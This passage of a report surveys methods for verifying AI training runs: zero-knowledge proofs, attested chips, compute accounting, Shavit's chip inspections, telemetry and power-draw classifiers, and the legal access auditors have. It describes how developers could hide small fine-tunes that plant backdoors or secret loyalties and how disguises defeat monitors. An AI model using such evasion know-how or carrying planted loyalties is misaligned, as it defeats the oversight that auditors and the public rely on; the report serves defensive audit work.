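Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that both problems can be solved by letting the chips train normally and afterwards proving only randomly chosen parts of the real calculation. The developer would commit to the procedure, the data and the starting weights before training. During the run, it would use Merkle trees to commit to intermediate results from every layer at every step, while a device belonging to the auditor would record hashes of the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, the developer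 could publish consistent commitments for a run that never happened.

The auditor could then pick a step, a calculation within it, and some random entries in the result. The developer would redo that calculation and prove in zero knowledge that the entries were correct and matched both its earlier commitments and the recorded traffic. If 1% of the entries in the result were wrong, an auditor who checked 4,605 of them would miss the error with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. Because the auditor checks only a sample, it would probably miss an error in a single entry or in a step that nobody picked.

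The auditor would see only a hash of the developer's procedure, so the model's design would stay secret. The developer could also commit in advance to a limit on, for example, the total number of calculations, and each proof would include a running total that must stay below the limit.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the developer's extra costs at $2–10 million. They think a working demonstration could be ready in about three years. These are projections for a system nobody has built, and the researchers list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that *backpropagation*, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, was done correctly for a network with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this, presumably meaning with the chips' real arithmetic,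 because zkDL has handled ten million weights with approximate arithmetic. If it turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

The proposal covers only the pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token. This excludes several leading models, such as Kimi K2, which use only a small part of their weights at a time. The proposal also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so it would apply to Olmo 3's pretraining but not to the stage in which Olmo learned from its own answers.

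### Attested hardware

Another option is to use hardware to certify the training as it happens. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, and the company Mithril Security. It uses a *trusted platform module*, a security chip that most servers already contain. When the server starts, the chip records hashes of the basic software, which change if anyone has tampered with it. A signed certificate then links the training code and data to the resulting weights.

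The training platform in *AIBoMGen* issues similar certificates, but everyone has to trust the platform's operator. Attested hardware shifts much of that trust to the chipmaker. Some processors also run programs in an isolated area called a *trusted execution environment*. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, this can keep the program, its inputs and its outputs confidential while certifying that the program produced the outputs. An auditor could therefore verify a run without seeing the developer's data.

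Attestation requires much less extra computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the computer does the work once in the ordinary way. But the auditor must trust that the manufacturer designed the chip properly, keeps its signing keys safe, and has left no way for someone with physical access to interfere. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that only a handful of companies make such hardware, which is a problem for international agreements because some countries will not trust another country's manufacturer. They expect chips designed specifically to verify AI training to take six to ten years to reach regulators.

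Aguirre and Millet's demonstration is far from that scale. It works only for fine-tuning on publicly available data, using rented Microsoft machines, and no third party has audited it. The certificate identifies the data, but someone still has to check whether the data is safe. Aguirre and Millet therefore overstate what the certificate can do when they write that it would let a verifier confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They also list the detection of poisoned data among the problems they have yet to address.

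### Correct proofs of harmful training

All of these methods have that limit. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted computing can certify which website the report came from, but not whether it is raining in New York. Similarly, a developer could prove that it had trained a model on 52,000 everyday questions and short answers, and the answers could still carry a hidden preference like the one Draganov and colleagues planted in theirs. A proof covering Google's misdirected penalty would also have been valid, because the computers ran the faulty code exactly as written.

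The starting point needs a proof as well. Jia and colleagues call for a *chain of trust*, in which a model built on another model comes with the proof for its predecessor, and so on back to random weights. For example, Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a proof of Cursor's training would not cover Moonshot's. If the earlier developer kept no suitable record, nobody can complete the chain afterwards.

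A proof also doesn't cover training done after it ended. The auditor can rule out a later stage only by checking that the released weights are the ones in the proof. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements about a model's data, code and settings that include the hash of the released file, so that anyone who downloads the file can check that the statements refer to it. The signature identifies who made the statements, but the auditor still needs evidence that they are true. Some legitimate changes also alter the hash, such as averaging several checkpoints, as Ai2 did, or storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The proof has to cover those conversions too.

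Customers who use a model over the internet can't calculate its hash. Aguirre and Millet warn that a dishonest provider could have one model certified and deploy another. Preventing this would require the computers that answer customers' requests to also attest which weights they are running.

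## Accounting for the computing power used

A proof of training covers only the run that the developer declared. To look for undeclared training, an auditor can compare how much computation the declared run needed with how much the developer's chips performed. An unexplained difference suggests undeclared work.

### Two estimates of one run

The unit of computation is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. EU law uses the total computation used in training to help determine which models are subject to extra duties, so the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate it in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

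The first estimate starts from the model. To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations:

computation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The second starts from the hardware:

computation = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

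For the pretraining of Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, the first formula gives about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ai2 used 512 H100 chips for 9.5 days and 1,024 for 35 days, or 40,704 chip-days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at full speed the chips would have done 3.48 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates agree if utilisation was 30%.

An auditor who assumed 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its worked examples, would get a hardware estimate 65% above the model estimate and might suspect a second run that never happened. Utilisation therefore has to come from measurements. Calculating it from the declared number of tokens would make the check circular. If the developer had used a third of the chips' time for something else, the calculation would just give a lower utilisation.

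An auditor can draw on several records for the hardware estimate:

| Record | What it contains | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips | Start, end, chips, user and command for each job | The developer |
| Cloud bill | Chip-hours rented | The cloud company |
| Electricity meter | Energy used by the site | The utility or the site's owner |
| Chip telemetry | How busy, hot and power-hungry each chip was | Whoever runs the machine's software |

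*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use the hardware formula to calculate the computation in each customer's jobs, add up the results, and check the total against the chip-hours they billed. The companies would report the totals twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, or to accredited auditors.

### A fine-tune within the margin of error

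Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. This takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform in 86 days. The developer then secretly fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens. That is a realistic amount of data for planting a hidden behaviour, since Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train a secret loyalty into a model, or 30 million tokens if the conversations averaged 500 tokens each.

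The fine-tune takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or five millionths of the original run. The whole cluster does that much work in 37 seconds. If the auditor's total is accurate to within 5%, the margin of error could cover 10,000 such fine-tunes. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which could cover 60,000.

Totals of computing power reveal large training stages much better than small ones. The 21 extra days of reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 took 4,704 chip-days, about 12% as many as pretraining took. If Ai2 had kept that stage secret, an auditor with totals accurate to 5% would have noticed it.

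Measuring electricity does not solve the problem for small stages, because the energy an operation takes depends on the numbers and the number format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the most expensive operations they measured took about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. Even in a single format, the cost varied by a factor of two. A developer can run the declared work cheaply, let the auditor assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

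hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy) / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the chip's time and the hidden work fills the other 58% in a format that runs twice as fast. The hidden work could then reach 1.16 times what the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period.

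That figure assumes every uncertainty favours the cheater at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity. With the most additional checks, including re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same limit applied to the 2,048 H100s in the example, they could still run about 340 of the secret fine-tunes every day.

Job-level records make a small fine-tune easier to find than a total does, because each job has its own entry. The fine-tune might use 32 chips for 40 minutes, which is a negligible share of the total but all of the work those chips did in that time. An auditor can select every job that read the model's weights and saved new ones, and ask the developer to explain each. The effort this takes depends on the number of jobs, regardless of their size.

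If someone deletes the fine-tuning job from the scheduler's log, the 32 chips it used appear to have been idle, but telemetry or a network log may show that they were in use. An auditor who finds such a mismatch can search the finished model for traces of what the fine-tuning was about. But a developer could instead label the job as an evaluation, or run it on a machine that is not in the records.

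### What blurs the sums

Both formulas work best for pretraining a simple model. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, and some answers may never be used for training. Suppose a model with P weights generates ten answers for every one used for training, and the answers used contain D tokens. Generating all the answers takes about 20PD FLOP and training takes 6PD. An auditor who applied the usual formula to the training tokens would therefore count less than a quarter of the total computation. Generating text also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, which makes the hardware estimate less certain.

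Legal definitions also complicate the accounting for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It does not count the computation for publicly available synthetic data, evaluations, failed experiments in generating data, or the training of reward models. A developer can therefore report a correct legal total that is far below the computation its chips performed. An auditor looking for hidden work needs the full total, with the excluded work listed separately.

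A developer could hide computing by attributing it to failed runs, because nobody expects those to have produced a useful model. The auditor can ask for the logs and last checkpoint of each failed run, and can be suspicious of implausible explanations of how computing was used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

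Technical choices also affect the count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can increase the number of operations the chips perform by up to a third. The Commission doesn't count this repeated work. Some models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Kimi K2 uses around 32 billion of its roughly one trillion, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so putting all of them into the first formula would overstate its training computation about thirtyfold.

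A developer can also move work elsewhere. If it rents chips from three cloud companies, each company sees only its own part of the work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that cloud companies would need a shared platform for exchanging information. Such a platform would not cover chips that the developer owns and has not declared.

### Shavit's chip inspections

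Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a check that does not rely on the developer's totals. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It has four parts:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each data-centre chip, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of a model's weights in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of this *snapshot* where the developer cannot alter it.
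3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a training transcript that leads to them. The inspectors check the transcript, for example by re-running segments.

The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ (log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)) × (Tₘ / T)

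where

q = (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

In these formulas, p is the desired chance of catching the run, H is the run's size in FLOP, and T is its length in days. The variable a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, C is the number of chips the developer owns, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips to finish in T days. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part, and the second bracket is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. So q is the chance that a single inspection succeeds. The factor Tₘ/T spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

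A developer with 100,000 chips that spends a year on a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs at least 190 of them for it, if each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Shavit assumes. Shavit also assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and that a monitoring period is 30 days. The probability q that a randomly chosen chip was used in the run and saved a snapshot of it during one period is then about 0.0018. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors have to examine about 105 chips a month, or 1,270 a year. In Shavit's calculations, using fewer chips for longer lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%, because it gives inspectors more opportunities to find one.

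If H is a legal limit, the guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H. Snapshots from the first H operations prove nothing, since the developer could have stopped there.

The scheme also assumes that the register is complete, the snapshot software is secure, and physical tampering leaves visible damage. Inspectors must be able to recognise a false transcript, which Shavit calls an open problem. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and some chips would need an exemption because they do other work, such as climate modelling.

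The secret fine-tune would probably go undetected. It takes about 0.9 chip-days, so at one snapshot every ten chip-days there is a 92% chance that it leaves no snapshot. Shavit says the framework does not apply to small-scale training or to the fine-tuning of existing models.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would account better for small stages of training. Each chip would attach a signed receipt to every result it passes on, recording how much computation went into the result and, if required, the hashes of the data. An auditor could trace the receipts for a finished set of weights back to the random weights that training started from. Any fine-tune, however small, would appear in this history. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this kind of hardware as still at an early design stage.

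### Telling training from other work

A developer might also claim that its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a model. Researchers have recently measured how well outsiders can tell the difference. There is a physical reason to expect that they can, since training takes about three times as many operations per token as *inference*, the ordinary use of a finished model.

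Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine measures, including power, temperature and memory use, at one-second intervals on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. When training was spread over several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even with a disguise it had not been trained on. Its detection rate was lowest, at 43–87%, for single-chip training disguised by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. These results assume that the readings are genuine, but a developer who controls the machine could falsify the readings unless the chips had tamper-resistant counters.

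A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and non-AI work. Using a classifier, they distinguished the three with 97% accuracy. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed inference with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of additional weights. The classifier caught 48–88% of these cases, and at least 98% after they added a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights change. This is encouraging for auditors, because an undisclosed training stage could well use LoRA.

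Both classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that was built from recordings of only the operator's declared work and flags anything different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few for a precise estimate, but at that rate a cluster of 2,048 chips would produce about 5,600 false alarms a day.

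The method also fails if the operator trains a model while the inspector is making the reference recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor's output did not reveal the problem, and the monitor still detected undisguised training when Kimpson tested it.

A power meter for a whole data centre is easier to install than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives their power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector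 still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this kind of disguise took 93–267% more computation.

The simulated data centre always had four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that these would rarely trigger it. The detector is therefore meant to find one dominant run and misses short fine-tunes by design. It can also mistake other work with a regular rhythm for training.

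Classification is also weaker in an audit of a known developer, because the company trains models openly and a secret fine-tune looks just like the training it has declared. Classification can expose the fine-tune only on chips that are supposed to be idle or serving customers. Reinforcement learning already combines training and inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to separate as their patterns of computation converge.

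### Agreements between states

Governments that wanted to limit AI development by treaty would need checks that do not depend on trusting each other's companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but that nobody understands the dangers well enough to do so. It therefore proposes excluding computers too weak for a large training run and checking that the remaining chips are not being used for one. Verification would then focus mainly on computation, and the agreement would not cover small but dangerous fine-tunes.

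Shavit estimates how many inspectors such a system would need, assuming the world had 10 million data-centre chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, compared with the 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

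The estimate covers only chips on the register. To find unregistered chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using satellite and infrared images, documents from companies that supply data centres, and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors could also visit declared data centres during construction to check the plans for hidden rooms. However, developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which are each harder to find than one large data centre.

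## What laws and audit agreements let auditors see

No such treaty exists, so auditors depend on national and state laws, and on contracts with the companies they audit. Many of these arrangements cover only the finished model or the company's own account of its training. These laws go furthest:

| Law | Who sees the material | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | The public | A summary of the training data |
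| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The public | A summary of the training data in a set format |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53, 91 and 92 | EU officials, on request | Technical documents, further information and the model |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the auditor needs to check that the developer obeys the Act |

None of them routinely gives an outsider the data files, logs or checkpoints. Under China's sampling rule, by contrast, an assessor reads items from the data itself.

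### Public summaries of training data

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data before they release a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, in the state. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the twelve topics the summary must cover, including who owned or supplied the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model, and fine-tuning counts as an update if it materially changes what the system can do.

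The summary can be very general, so it may not expose an undisclosed stage. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced an earlier requirement to describe each dataset with one for a "high-level summary". The firm asks whether a plain list of sources would now be enough. *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own, although the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. The twelve topics don't include the model that the developer started from, so Cursor could apparently have described the data it used for Composer 2 without naming Kimi K2.5.

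OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together. It lists public material, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. An auditor could not use it to identify a single document or training stage.

In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary is more specific than California's list. It asks most companies to name the top 10% of the domains they scraped text from, ranked by how much content each supplied. A newspaper could check the list to see whether a developer had scraped its site. But the list would probably omit the website of someone who had planted a few hundred poisoned pages, because a site that small would be in the other 90%.

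Orr (2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*) calls early compliance with the two laws vague, but doubts that more detail about the contents would help much, because readers still wouldn't learn why a developer chose and filtered the data as it did. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how their web crawlers decide which pages to collect. Orr also complains that dataset documentation makes improvised decisions look orderly in hindsight. That is a good argument for logging decisions as people make them, as Ojewale and colleagues propose. But for an auditor looking for poisoned data, a list of addresses and hashes would be more useful than an explanation of the developer's choices.

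xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, wants the courts to block AB 2013. It argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could tip off rivals about which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

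In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, so the ruling will not settle the constitutional questions. Even if xAI eventually won on trade secrets, its argument would carry less weight against confidential audits, because a secret shown to an auditor who must keep it confidential is still a secret.

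### What EU officials can demand

Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office if asked. The documentation must describe the training process, the sources and filtering of the data, the amount of computation and the training time. The main exception is for openly published models that don't pose a systemic risk.

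Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission began enforcing the rules for these models in August 2026.

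The technical documentation is still the developer's own account. An official who doubted it could ask for a training log or a set of checkpoints under Article 91, but the developer might dispute that the Commission needed them. For *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act explicitly entitles national authorities to full access to the training datasets where they need it. The articles on general-purpose models contain no equivalent rule.

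### Audits in American law

Several US states require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans. Under California's law, SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces this approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

Starting in 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies to companies with revenues above $500 million and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Pretraining Olmo 3 took about a hundredth of that. Neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Companies that break the Illinois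 law face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety plan and the Act's other safety rules, and is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" to do so. These could include training records. For example, the safety plan must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, and an auditor could hardly check that without seeing who had access to the weights. Computing records may also be necessary to show which models exceed 10²⁶ operations.

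The audit provisions don't mention training data, logs or checkpoints. The safety plan covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, so a developer could argue that an auditor doesn't need to search its fine-tuning data for a hidden preference for a politician.

The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. It must keep the full audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". This rule doesn't cover the evidence behind the report, so a developer could delete old logs and checkpoints before the first audit in 2028 without breaking the rule.

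Other states are still deciding who qualifies as an auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. As described there, none of the three measures gives auditors a right to see anything in particular.

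OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in Congress, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the bill but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The same objection applies in Illinois, where an auditor who arrives a year after a training run can read only the records the developer kept.

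Some companies have promised to hire auditors much sooner. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
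| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and set no date for an auditor to finish. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31. None of the five promises covers access to data or logs, so auditors will probably have to negotiate for it.

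### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can have the same name and involve very different amounts of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. The access at each level includes everything from the levels below:

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to training records | Assumption about deception |
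|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions | The company's statements about training | The company is telling the truth |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals | Samples of logs, parts of the training data, records of how the company allocated computing power | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative |
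| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models | The training data, detailed logs and computing accounts with cryptographic evidence | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, with checks on how the company deploys them | Tamper-evident logs and attested hardware | The company may use large resources to cheat |

At level 1, an auditor may learn about training only from people with an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues still recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems in general, because it is achievable now and better than self-assessment. They want the most advanced developers to move to level 2 soon. A level 2 auditor can catch carelessness, such as reporting only favourable test results, but not a training run the company has concealed.

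A Level 3 audit would expose large undisclosed training runs. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level, the auditor confirms that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. A small secret fine-tune would be far below any practical threshold, so an auditor would have to find it in the detailed logs or by examining the model.

Only level 4 is meant to catch small hidden runs. Brundage and colleagues call it infeasible today, but think it might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment begins soon. That looks optimistic for the hardware, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that specialised chips would take six to ten years. Level 4 also includes some measures that don't depend on new technology, such as unannounced inspections, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, and rewards for employees who report unexplained computing.

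More access to one model also doesn't help an auditor find a problem in another. A developer has many models at once, including intermediate checkpoints, internal research versions and fine-tunes for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about the flagship product and still miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. At level 2 and above, the auditor would at least compare the audited model statistically with the one customers use.

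### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons not to share their training records. A rival could copy the mix of data, the filters and the reward functions, which took many expensive experiments to develop. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

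Stolen or leaked records can also cause harm. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and leaked filter code would help people poison the training data. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law prevents the company from sharing freely, and export controls may restrict what it can show to foreign nationals.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company at Illinois's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue. The time its engineers spend answering auditors' questions may matter more than the fee.

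Companies in other industries already let outsiders inspect confidential material. Before a merger, they often put sensitive documents in a *clean room*, an isolated physical or digital space. Only a *clean team* may read them, and its members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could set up a clean room for auditors on its own premises. It could also give auditors computers that it monitors, divide the material among several auditors so that none sees all of it, and make them liable for leaks.

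With *limited queries*, the auditor sends a question or a program to the data and receives only the result. For example, the auditor could ask how many fine-tuning examples came from one supplier without reading any of them. Anthropic and AISI have tested OpenMined's software for such queries in the secure area of Nvidia H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in use. The company could still run the query on a doctored copy of the data unless it had published a hash of the data beforehand. Zero-knowledge proofs would offer stronger protection if they became practical for large models.

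These arrangements make some kinds of process audit much harder. An auditor can read a reward function in a locked room, but scanning 260 million documents or re-running a stretch of training takes a lot of computing power, which the developer would have to supply. A ban on notes makes it hard to compare a log with a cloud company's bill. If the developer can watch the auditor's searches, it learns what the auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that stop companies from observing or influencing the tests.

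Documents can also be useless without someone to explain them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. This seems right for training records, since an engineer could quickly explain that an apparent sign of tampering came from averaging checkpoints.

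### Outsiders who have seen training material

A few outsiders have seen parts of a training record. AISI compared two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis of how it had accidentally graded its models' written reasoning. OpenAI also plans to let outside groups test models during training, which should give them intermediate versions that the public never gets.

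A lawsuit led to one of the most direct inspections of training data. *The New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI gave their lawyers and experts two virtual machines on which to search its training data for the newspapers' articles. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI engineers had erased the search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the original folders and file names, so the lawyers said they could not use it to establish where the articles had been used to build the models. They had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

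These inspectors saw far more than a reader of OpenAI's AB 2013 summary does. They also had an easier task than an auditor looking for poisoned data, because they already had copies of the articles they were searching for. But they depended on machines owned by the company under investigation. An auditor in that position needs to store results where the company can't alter them, even by accident.

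### Who pays the auditor and who edits the report

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic would give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams and let them publish their findings. It could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he would welcome outside evaluators. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions the companies should meet first.

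Evaluators with that much access could read training logs as the developer made them, without waiting for an annual audit. But they might become too friendly with the staff. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

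Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included barring evaluators from working at two companies at once and having company employees watch them work. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent this kind of observation during tests.

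*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses to Reuters. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while new ones need its approval to publish reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators say so when the cuts are large. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

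Control over publication matters more for a process audit than for a test of the finished model. A tester can report how often a model misbehaved without revealing how the company built it. An auditor who finds a faulty reward function or poisoned data may have to describe the function or name the data supplier, and a company could plausibly call either a trade secret. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions. In Illinois, a developer that redacts the published audit report will have to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

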